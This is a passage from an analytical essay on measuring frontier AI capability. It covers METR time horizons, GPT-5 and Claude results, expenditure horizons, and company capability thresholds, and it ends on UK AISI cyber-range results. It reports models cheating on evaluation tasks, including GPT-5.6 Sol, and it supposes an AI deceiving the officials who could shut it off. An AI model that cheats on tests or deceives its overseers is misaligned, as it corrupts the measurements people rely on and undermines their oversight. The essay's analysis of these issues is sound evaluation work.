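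METR then hired skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they could, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

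METR gives the model software that lets it use tools, then runs the model six times on each task. A program scores the results. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's 50 percent horizon, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

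The logarithms count doublings, so going from one hour to two has the same effect on the exponent as going from one minute to two. The slope β sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50 percent. The curve has the same shape as the one behind Epoch's index, but Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, while METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people on it.

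### One model, several horizons

In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. On the original suite, METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes for 50 percent success and 27 minutes for 80 percent. An 80 percent chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The exponent therefore has to reach 1.386 for a 27-minute task, which gives the slope:

β = 1.386 / log₂(289 / 27) = 1.386 / 3.42 = 0.405

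An 8-hour task is 480 minutes, or 0.73 doublings longer than the horizon. Multiplying 0.73 by 0.405 gives 0.297, so

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^0.297) = 0.43

The model should therefore complete about 43 percent of attempts at 8-hour tasks, nearly as many as at 5-hour ones. Because the slope is shallow, its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, but it still fails quite often on short tasks.

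OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months earlier, had a steeper curve. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives its horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, which makes its slope 0.565. The two curves predict these success rates:

| Human time for the task | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 96% |
| 10 minutes | 89% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 71% |
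| 8 hours | 26% | 43% |

The choice of success rate can change which model ranks first. Opus 4.5's time horizon is more than twice GPT-5's at 50 percent success, but only two minutes longer at 80 percent. On tasks shorter than about 20 minutes, GPT-5 has a slightly higher success rate on the fitted curves. Extending those curves to 99 percent success gives GPT-5 a horizon of 29 seconds and Opus 4.5 one of 7 seconds. METR does not report horizons at 99 percent, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

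The 50 percent is an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore help with the tasks that had mixed results, but not with those it always failed.

### Growth rates

In January 2026 METR published new estimates from a suite of 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more had risen from 14 to 31. The next table shows how long the leading horizon took to double, depending on where the trend starts.

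| Trend starts in | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, larger suite | Yearly growth, larger suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row for the larger suite still uses the old estimates for models from before 2023. Horizons have grown faster in recent years on both suites, but changing the tasks shortened the latest doubling time by almost a fifth. On the larger suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. In March it also corrected an error in its curve fitting that had affected the measurements.

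*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, puts the recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' compute. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. If Faisal's figures are right, growth had not slowed by November 2026.

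The capability index gives a similar pace. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At the index's pace of 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because both measures depend heavily on work that a computer can check.

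A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* observed that the 80 percent horizon had risen steeply up to OpenAI's o3, in April 2025, and then seemed to return to its earlier, slower growth. Another reported that some METR staff suspected noise had inflated the recent 50 percent figures. This fits the comparison of GPT-5 with Opus 4.5, in which the 50 percent horizon doubled while the 80 percent horizon barely changed.

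### A suite that models outgrew

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that models failed. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote that the description of the estimate as "extremely noisy" was meant literally. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the larger task suite "nearly saturated".

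In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of at least 16 hours and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The human times for the longest tasks are also weakly supported, because METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26.

Cheating made the next result even harder to interpret. In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, or more than four doublings. Counting a cheating run as a failure may hide an ability the model would have shown without cheating, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. The right choice depends on what the test is for, so better statistics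 can't settle it. For example, someone worried about a system evading its restrictions might care more about whether the model cheated than whether it could do the task.

METR introduced a newer task suite on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs clearly useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Faisal puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week.

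About nine months passed between the "nearly saturated" report and the new suite. If horizons double every four months, they grow almost fivefold in that time. A government relying on the chart for warning would have had no reliable measurement of the leading models for much of the year.

### Few tasks, all of one kind

*How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, and that the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. One or two extra successes could therefore raise a model's horizon considerably. The post also notes that the subjects of these tasks are public, and that many are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, which developers were already training their models on. A company could therefore raise its score without trying to, and its model might be no better at other work.

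The post's example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed nearly 60 percent of attempts at one- to two-hour tasks but had an estimated horizon of only 59 minutes. It failed every two- to four-hour task, which lowered the whole curve. Only six tasks were in that range, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model for them because the skill is dangerous.

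A co-author of the original METR paper replied that the small number and narrow range of tasks were near the top of his list of reasons why people overrate time horizons. The larger suite helped somewhat. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The same post argues that horizons add little to plain accuracy. Its author used only each model's overall success rate and the lengths of the tasks, assumed the same slope for every model, and got the same exponential trend. The author suspected that the trend followed almost automatically from the kind of curve METR fits. A METR employee, speaking personally, disagreed because other curves also give exponential growth. The employee said the growth arises because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time and models' raw scores on them improve at a roughly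 steady rate. Another commenter assumed no particular curve and found a similar trend with wider margins of error.

The trend is therefore well supported, but its meaning is less certain. One commenter noted that Opus 4.5 had an overall score of 75 percent, GPT-5 70 percent and o3 66 percent. These small differences in score made Opus 4.5's time horizon about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. The commenter doubted that a person who scored 75 percent would be three times as good a software engineer as one who scored 65. A METR researcher disagreed with part of this argument, saying that METR had built its suite to cover a very wide range of task lengths, which many benchmarks don't. A doubled horizon means that the model succeeds equally often at tasks twice as long, which doesn't necessarily make it twice as capable.

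Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, rejects human time as a scale of difficulty, though he praises the care that went into the tasks. Some tasks, such as long multiplication, are slow for people but easy for machines. Across METR's whole original suite, human time explained 83 percent of the variation in the models' average success from task to task. When a commenter left out the tasks that take people a few seconds, the figure fell to about 51 percent. METR staff replied that narrowing the range of lengths is bound to lower it. They are right about the statistics, but the longer tasks are the ones that matter for any danger, and for those human time leaves about half the variation unexplained.

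Task lengths also depend on the people METR timed. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin complains that they were an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers. In the original study, almost half of the attempts on the main set of longer tasks failed, and METR left the failures out when it calculated task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested, it would have underestimated how long those tasks are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

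METR reports similar exponential trends outside software, but with very different horizons, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The software tasks are tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues rated them on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, though they improved about as fast on these as on the tidier ones. METR later found that success rates were substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

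### The same models at work

AI companies have begun to publish how often models succeed at tasks their own researchers give them. Naam estimates from these figures that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extending METR's chart with the capability index gives a horizon 33 times as long as the OpenAI estimate.

METR had found a reason to expect some of this gap. When it tried the method on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code. METR's task lengths are closer to a contractor's time, whereas a company's researchers know their own systems. If that familiarity accounts for a factor of 5 to 18 in the 33-fold gap, the remaining factor of roughly 2 to 7 could have other causes, such as vaguer instructions or messier work.

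A constant gap would only delay the forecasts. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 33 takes about 20 months. But the gap may be growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's curve to each month's two success rates, the 50 percent horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling about every five months, while the 80 percent horizon grew only from 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough, especially at 80 percent, which is far above the reported success rates. But they agree with Naam's finding that the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

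OpenAI's figures could also understate the improvement. iXBT reports that the company warns its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the agents got better. If researchers give each new model harder work, the success rate can stay flat even as the models improve.

### Which horizon would be decisive?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed grading artificial general intelligence (AGI) by time. He defines a *t*-AGI as a system that outperforms most human experts at most tasks that take them time *t*, so a one-hour AGI would do this for hour-long tasks. This standard is much more demanding than METR's horizon, which requires only a 50 percent success rate, mostly on software tasks. A model with a 40-hour horizon in software, but one a hundred times shorter in most other work, would not be a one-hour AGI, because in that other work it would complete 24-minute tasks only half the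 time. Ngo's definition covers more of what makes a system powerful, but nobody has a set of tasks broad enough to measure it, and it does not specify a value of *t* at which the balance of power would shift.

Forecasters have had to choose a value themselves. Kokotajlo forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI able to take over all the programming at a leading AI company. In April 2026 he cut his estimate of the horizon such a system would need from three years to one, though he had no finished automated coder to check either number against. A factor of three is about 1.6 doublings, so at one doubling every four months the change brings his date forward by a little over six months.

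If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of 40 working hours when it came out in September 2026, and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach a month (167 hours by METR's count) in the spring of 2027, a year in the spring of 2028 and three years near the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues, using the slower trend of early 2025, had expected a month-long horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. While growth stays this fast, even a large disagreement about the threshold changes the date it is reached by only a year or two. That difference is tolerable in a forecast, but much less so in a rule for deciding whether a particular model has reached the threshold.

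Recent evidence suggests that even the rough size of the threshold is uncertain. *METR Time Horizons* included a guess that models with six-month horizons would probably let AI companies do their internal research about twice as fast. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Public models then had horizons of about a week, roughly a twenty-fifth of six months, so anyone waiting for them to reach six months would have had no warning of any doubling. Anthropic's internal models may have been better, though, and the study's estimate may be wrong.

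A single number is inadequate partly because the success rate an actor needs depends on the task. A thief trying thousands of locked doors can profit from a method that usually fails, if failed attempts have few consequences. A system trying to deceive the officials who could switch it off may get only one chance. A time horizon measured at 50 percent success greatly overstates what that system could do reliably, and even 80 percent leaves a one in five chance of exposure. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* made a similar point about military operations, where failure does serious harm and is often irreversible.

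People can also divide long projects into short tasks. METR tries to exclude tasks that split easily, so it would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour work. But a skilled manager might break a month-long project into day-long pieces, each with its own check, and give them to a model with a one-day horizon. Together, the manager and the model could complete a project well beyond the model's measured horizon.

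Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* uses kinds of work as thresholds instead of lengths of time, such as fully automating AI research or doing every task a person can do at a computer. These thresholds are closer to strategic significance than a number of hours, but no chart shows in advance when AI will reach them. Zvi considers it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity will pass the point of no return during 2027.

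METR's tasks also involve almost no opposition. Kwa and colleagues note that none involves interacting with another autonomous agent, and that few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Only five of the original tasks required code that would hold up against an adversary. A model can therefore have a time horizon of a week on METR's suite without ever having faced an opponent who wanted to win, whereas Deep Blue's programmers could learn its strength only by having it play such opponents.

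## How long, and how much money, does an AI need to reach a goal?

A model with a one-week time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person a week. It may finish each of them in an afternoon, but its user may still wait months for the result they wanted. Three quantities are easy to confuse: how long a task takes a person, how long the AI runs, and the time to goal, which is the calendar time a system, or an actor using it, needs to bring about a specified result in the world.

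Of the three measures, time to goal comes closest to measuring strategic significance, because opponents can respond while the AI is working. If a hospital needs 14 days to patch a software flaw, an attacker who can exploit it within three days gets in and one who needs 20 does not, whatever their models score on a benchmark. But time to goal is also the hardest to measure, because someone has to pursue the goal to the end, and the result depends on who used the system and who opposed them.

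Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a study from OpenAI, estimated all three quantities for office work. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, and a sample of 220 took an expert 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, so it was 90 times as fast. However, an expert needed 109 minutes to judge a piece of work, and preferred the model's version to the human one only 39 percent of the time. If experts try the model once, check the result and do the job themselves whenever it falls short, a task takes them on average

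4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's speed compared with an expert's | 327 times | 90 times |
| How often graders preferred the model's work | 12.5% | 39% |
| Overall gain, trying the model once | 0.87 times | 1.12 times |
| Overall gain, retrying until the work is good enough | 0.46 times | 1.39 times |

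GPT-4o ran more than three times as fast as GPT-5, but using it would have slowed the experts down. By the same formula, a model that answered instantly but was no better than GPT-5 would raise the gain only from 1.12 to 1.14. A model that always beat the expert would raise it to 3.6, and the gain could hardly go higher as long as someone still spent 109 minutes checking the work.

These figures are calculated from averages, since nobody timed experts working this way. They may understate the benefit of using the models, because they assume that a second try is no better than the first and that nobody has to check the human's work. They also leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which could outweigh any time saved.

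### Faster thinking and fewer steps

Computer designers know this pattern as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a job runs *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

In a 100-day research project, 80 days might go to thinking and 20 to waiting for experiments. If the thinking goes 100 times as fast, it takes 0.8 days and the whole project takes 20.8 days, about 4.8 times as fast as before. If the thinking goes 1,000 times as fast, the project takes 20.08 days, so the further tenfold increase in speed saves only about 17 hours. Even that saving assumes that ten times the operations per second makes the thinking ten times as fast.

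Better judgement can bring the project below 20 days because it can remove experiments. Suppose the waiting consists of ten experiments of two days each, and a better researcher would have known that seven weren't worth running. The waiting falls to six days and the whole project to 6.8 days, a speedup of almost 15 times. Two systems with the same FLOP/s could differ by that much.

The number of steps that judgement can remove depends on the problem. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) considers research in which testing ideas is the bottleneck. If the quality of every idea is an independent random draw, the only way to find a good one is to test it, so AI does not help. If the ideas have some underlying structure, earlier results give information about the untested ones, and AI could help a great deal. Machine learning is probably somewhere in between. Researchers can learn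 something about large models from small experiments, but a technique that works on a small model often fails on a large one.

### How long did the Bun port take?

The translation of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust is one of the few large projects done by AI that have a published timetable. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to use Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team would have needed a year to translate the 535,496 lines. He did it in 11 days in May 2026, using about 50 automated workflows that ran Anthropic's Claude.

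Writing the code took less time than getting it to work. After about three hours of planning with Claude, an analysis of how the program used memory, and a trial on three files, Sumner set 64 copies of Claude to work, some writing code and others looking for mistakes. They produced up to 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked at first. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the code took about two days, and fixing the compiler errors, about 16,000 by Sumner's count, took about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time was spent getting Bun's own tests to pass. Some delays would have remained even if Claude had thought faster, because a single search command could freeze the machine's disk for minutes, and the machine ran out of space and crashed several times. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the output and correcting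 the workflows.

The elapsed time also depends on what counts as finished. The 11 days end on 14 May, when the tests passed on all six platforms. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, began using the Rust version on 17 June, 44 days after the start. Willison (2026), a software developer, checked this by examining his own copy of Claude Code, where he found the names of 563 Rust files. On 19 July, after 76 days, the latest stable public version was still the one from 12 May, although a preview of the Rust version was out. Compared with Sumner's year, the gain is about 33-fold if the project ended when the tests passed and about 8-fold if it ended when Claude Code adopted the result. The second comparison is a little unfair, since a human team would also have needed time between passing the tests and releasing the program.

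The year is Sumner's own estimate, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The job also suited an AI unusually well, because the old program already specified what the new one should do, and a test suite with a million checks could show where the two differed.

### What more spending buys

An actor with more money can let a model work longer or run more copies of it. A single score does not show how much this helps, so it is better to treat the score as a function of spending. This table gives made-up scores for two AI agents and a person on one task.

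| Spending | Agent A | Agent B | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| $100 | 50 | 40 | 15 |
| $1,000 | 52 | 60 | 50 |
| $10,000 | 52 | 70 | 80 |

Most benchmarks report the score at a fixed cost. If agent A scores higher at $10 and agent B scores higher at $1,000, the choice of budget determines which one ranks first. A fixed budget works well only if it is large enough for the scores to have levelled off.

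The cost of reaching a fixed score measures how much people must pay for an ability that already exists. Agent A reaches 50 points for $100 but never reaches 60, so it has no cost at that score. The measure is therefore useful for tracking how an existing ability spreads, but much less useful for noticing a new one.

Human-equivalent time converts an agent's score into the time a person would need to match it. Agent A scores 50 points for $100. A person would need ten hours to achieve the same score, which would cost $1,000 at $100 an hour. This measure is easy to understand, but it describes only one point on the agent's curve. Spending ten times as much on agent A would raise its human-equivalent time to barely more than ten hours.

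For tasks that either succeed or fail, Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine price and reliability:

cost per success = cost of one attempt / chance of success

If an attempt costs $2 and works one time in five, each success costs $10 on average. A model that costs $6 per attempt but works three times in four is cheaper overall, at $8 per success. If a model never succeeds, its cost per success is infinite. Erol and colleagues calculate this cost separately for each problem and compare it with the cost of hiring an expert. Averaging over many problems could mislead. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others would seem to need two attempts per success, when it needs one attempt for each problem in the first half and can't solve the rest.

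The formula also assumes that users can recognise a success and that a failed attempt loses them only the money they spent on it, so it does not suit deceptions or attacks that can be tried only once.

### Measured curves

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how scores rise with the inference compute spent on a task in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models, three successive ones each from Anthropic and OpenAI, far larger token budgets than usual. When its working memory filled up, a model replaced the earlier steps with a summary and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers in one run. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without.

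| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

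Models scored almost 12 points higher in mathematics when they used ten times as many tokens, but even a more than 600-fold increase barely raised scores in medicine. The mathematics figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models. Gains in software engineering were small partly because the budgets were already large.

The results on hacking matter more for strategic significance. McFadyen and colleagues reused data on 71 cybersecurity puzzles and a simulated 32-step network attack. On the puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On the network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. A government that tests a model with a smaller budget than an attacker can afford may therefore underestimate what the attacker can do with it.

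This problem may grow as models improve. Across the five main benchmarks and the hacking puzzles, newer models solved more tasks on all six and solved them more reliably on five, but used fewer tokens per solution on only four. Much of the difference between old and new models appears at large budgets, which tests with small budgets don't measure.

The score also depends on whether the user can check the answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, being able to resubmit added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit to a user without feedback, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, and the user would still have to work out which one that was.

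Splitting a token budget across ten parallel runs can take roughly a tenth of the time needed to use it all in one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the full budget this way raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 42 to 61 percent. In mathematics, ten runs did better than one only when the total budget was close to 10 million tokens, because each run needed about a million to make enough progress. With a smaller budget, splitting it to save time would have solved fewer problems than a single run.

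### The expenditure horizon

In the made-up table, the person overtakes agent A above $1,000 and agent B between $1,000 and $10,000. That point is the agent's expenditure horizon, the budget up to which it does at least as well as a human with the same budget. A buyer who wants the best result for the money should switch to a person earlier, once the next dollar buys more from the person than from the agent.

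The measure assumes that agents start well and then run out of ideas sooner than people do. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent improving an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Once the robot has picked the fruit it can reach, sending a second robot of the same height to the same tree gains little, even if the first picked as much as a person would have for the same money.

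METR tried the measure in July 2026 on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026, through 82 records.

To find out what progress costs when people make it, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records, which took about 142 hours and added up to a 9.8 percent improvement. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind each record from the code, then raised those estimates because they were lower than the contestants' own. METR concluded that each 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours of work, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded this to $2,500.

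METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, and five days to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 percent faster. GPT-5.5 made it about 1 percent faster and had a horizon of $2,300. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only some of the changes, which accounted for about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he called one of GPT-5.5's changes the "coolest one" of the batch.

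The agents were no faster than people either. If a person takes 16 hours to gain 1 percent, one person working eight hours a day would have gained 2.5 percent in the five days of a run.

METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, and the horizons change greatly with it:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
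| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The lowest assumption reverses the order of the two models. The true human cost may well be higher than $2,500, because the estimate leaves out one contestant's background thinking and discussion, which he put at about 500 hours over a year. By comparison, METR's total for all contestants since 2024 is only about 1,650 hours. The estimate also leaves out the work of researchers whose published ideas the contestants borrowed.

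The agents' results have other problems. Experiments used 70 to 90 percent of the money in most runs, and METR thinks its setup wasted much of it, although a cheaper setup would probably not have raised the largest improvement the agents reached. The starting record already included some work by AI, which left less for the agents to find. In trials from a much older record, some models had memorized improvements that people made later, and METR could not rule out that developers had trained their models on the contest itself. The trial also tested only agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either.

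### Goals that nobody can rehearse

The time and money an AI needs depend heavily on the goal. In the spring and summer of 2026, Sumner's AI agents translated half a million lines of code in 11 days, and METR's sped up a training program by about 1 percent in five days. The two projects used different models, but the jobs differed more. Sumner's agents had a finished program to copy, while METR's had to find improvements that dozens of contestants had missed. Neither result shows how long an AI would need for other kinds of goals, such as breaking a cipher or winning over a parliament.

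The expenditure horizon also stops being useful once agents do better than people at every budget. The curves for people and agents never cross, so the horizon has no finite value and further progress by the agents cannot raise it. The ratio of human cost to agent cost can still measure that progress, as long as people can reach the score in question. If a person needs $1,000 for a result that costs one agent $100 and its successor $10, the ratio rises from 10 to 100.

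The goals that would decide a struggle for power are the hardest to time, because nobody can try them out. A state cannot repeatedly disable a rival's air defences to estimate how long it takes. The first attempt might start a war, and the rival would then change its defences, so a second attempt would be a different task. Testers can time parts of such an operation on simulated networks, but the sum of those times may be too low, because it leaves out the delays that defenders cause, or too high, because an AI with good judgement might find a route that skips some of the steps.

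## Can tests of specific dangerous tasks show that a threshold has been crossed?

Nobody can rehearse the takeover of a rival's networks, but testers can give a model a smaller version of the task and see how far it gets. Several AI companies base their safety rules on such tests. They name abilities, called capability thresholds, that trigger stronger safeguards once someone judges that a model has them. Anthropic calls this an if-then commitment. For example, if a model can help people make dangerous weapons, then the company must protect it better against misuse and theft.

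A capability threshold is defined by a specific danger, unlike a compute limit or a score on Epoch's index. But someone still has to determine when a model has crossed it, usually with a test that is much safer and often easier than the real task.

### From a route to harm to a passing level

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that regulators or companies first decide how much risk is acceptable. American aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to one in a billion flight hours. Analysts would then trace how an AI model could lead to harm and work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit.

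Suppose the harm is the takeover of a company's network. An attacker has to get in, find the important machines, steal their passwords and take control before anyone notices. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, advises developers to look for bottlenecks where help from AI would make the most difference. If many criminals can get into a network but few know how to move through it, a test should measure the second skill. The developer then chooses a task to represent that step, such as taking over a simulated network, and a passing level, such as one success in ten attempts.

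The passing level is the hardest part to justify. Suppose that 200 groups try such an attack each year and 1 percent succeed, which makes two successful attacks. If society will accept one more, a model must not raise the success rate above 1.5 percent. A test of the model alone can't show whether it would, because that also depends on who can use the model and how defenders respond. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. The researchers still recommend capability thresholds as the main basis for decisions, because risk estimates are even less reliable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) also favours capability thresholds as a compromise, but leaves open how to tell when a model has crossed one.

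Developers also need to know when a model is getting close to a threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels. These are meant to go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google may test more often, or move the alert, if progress speeds up.

### How three companies word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each danger. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. Anthropic has a threshold called CB-2 for novel chemical and biological weapons, and a lower one for known weapons. Google's entries in this table come from the September 2025 version of its framework.

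| | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Gives people with basic training meaningful help to make known weapons, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
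| Anthropic | No formal threshold in the policy in force until February 2026 | Can take the place of world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon |
| Google | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

A model could cross one company's threshold without crossing another's. OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds by what a model can do. Google defines its thresholds by how much harm would follow, so its testers also have to estimate what attackers would do with the model. OpenAI's wording still leaves a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published online, calls the High level for cyberattacks vague and the Critical level extremely high. It also warns that the High level might not cover models that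 make human hackers far more effective before they automate anything.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, completed them 73 percent of the time.

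Each exercise tests a few skills in isolation, while a real attack combines dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average in runs of up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

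Both ranges were easier than most real targets. The model started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and it was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The end-to-end attacks in both of OpenAI's cyber thresholds are on hardened targets, so finishing one of these ranges does not show that a model has reached either threshold. Taking over a small company's network would not shift the balance of power between states, though doing it to thousands of companies at once might.

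### Why the first completion can come suddenly

As with the earlier 20-step task, steady gains at each step can look like a sudden new ability. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of completing each of 32 steps, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attempt. Then

chance of finishing = p³²

average number of steps completed = p × (1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

| Success at each step | Average steps completed | Attempts finished |
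|---|---|---|
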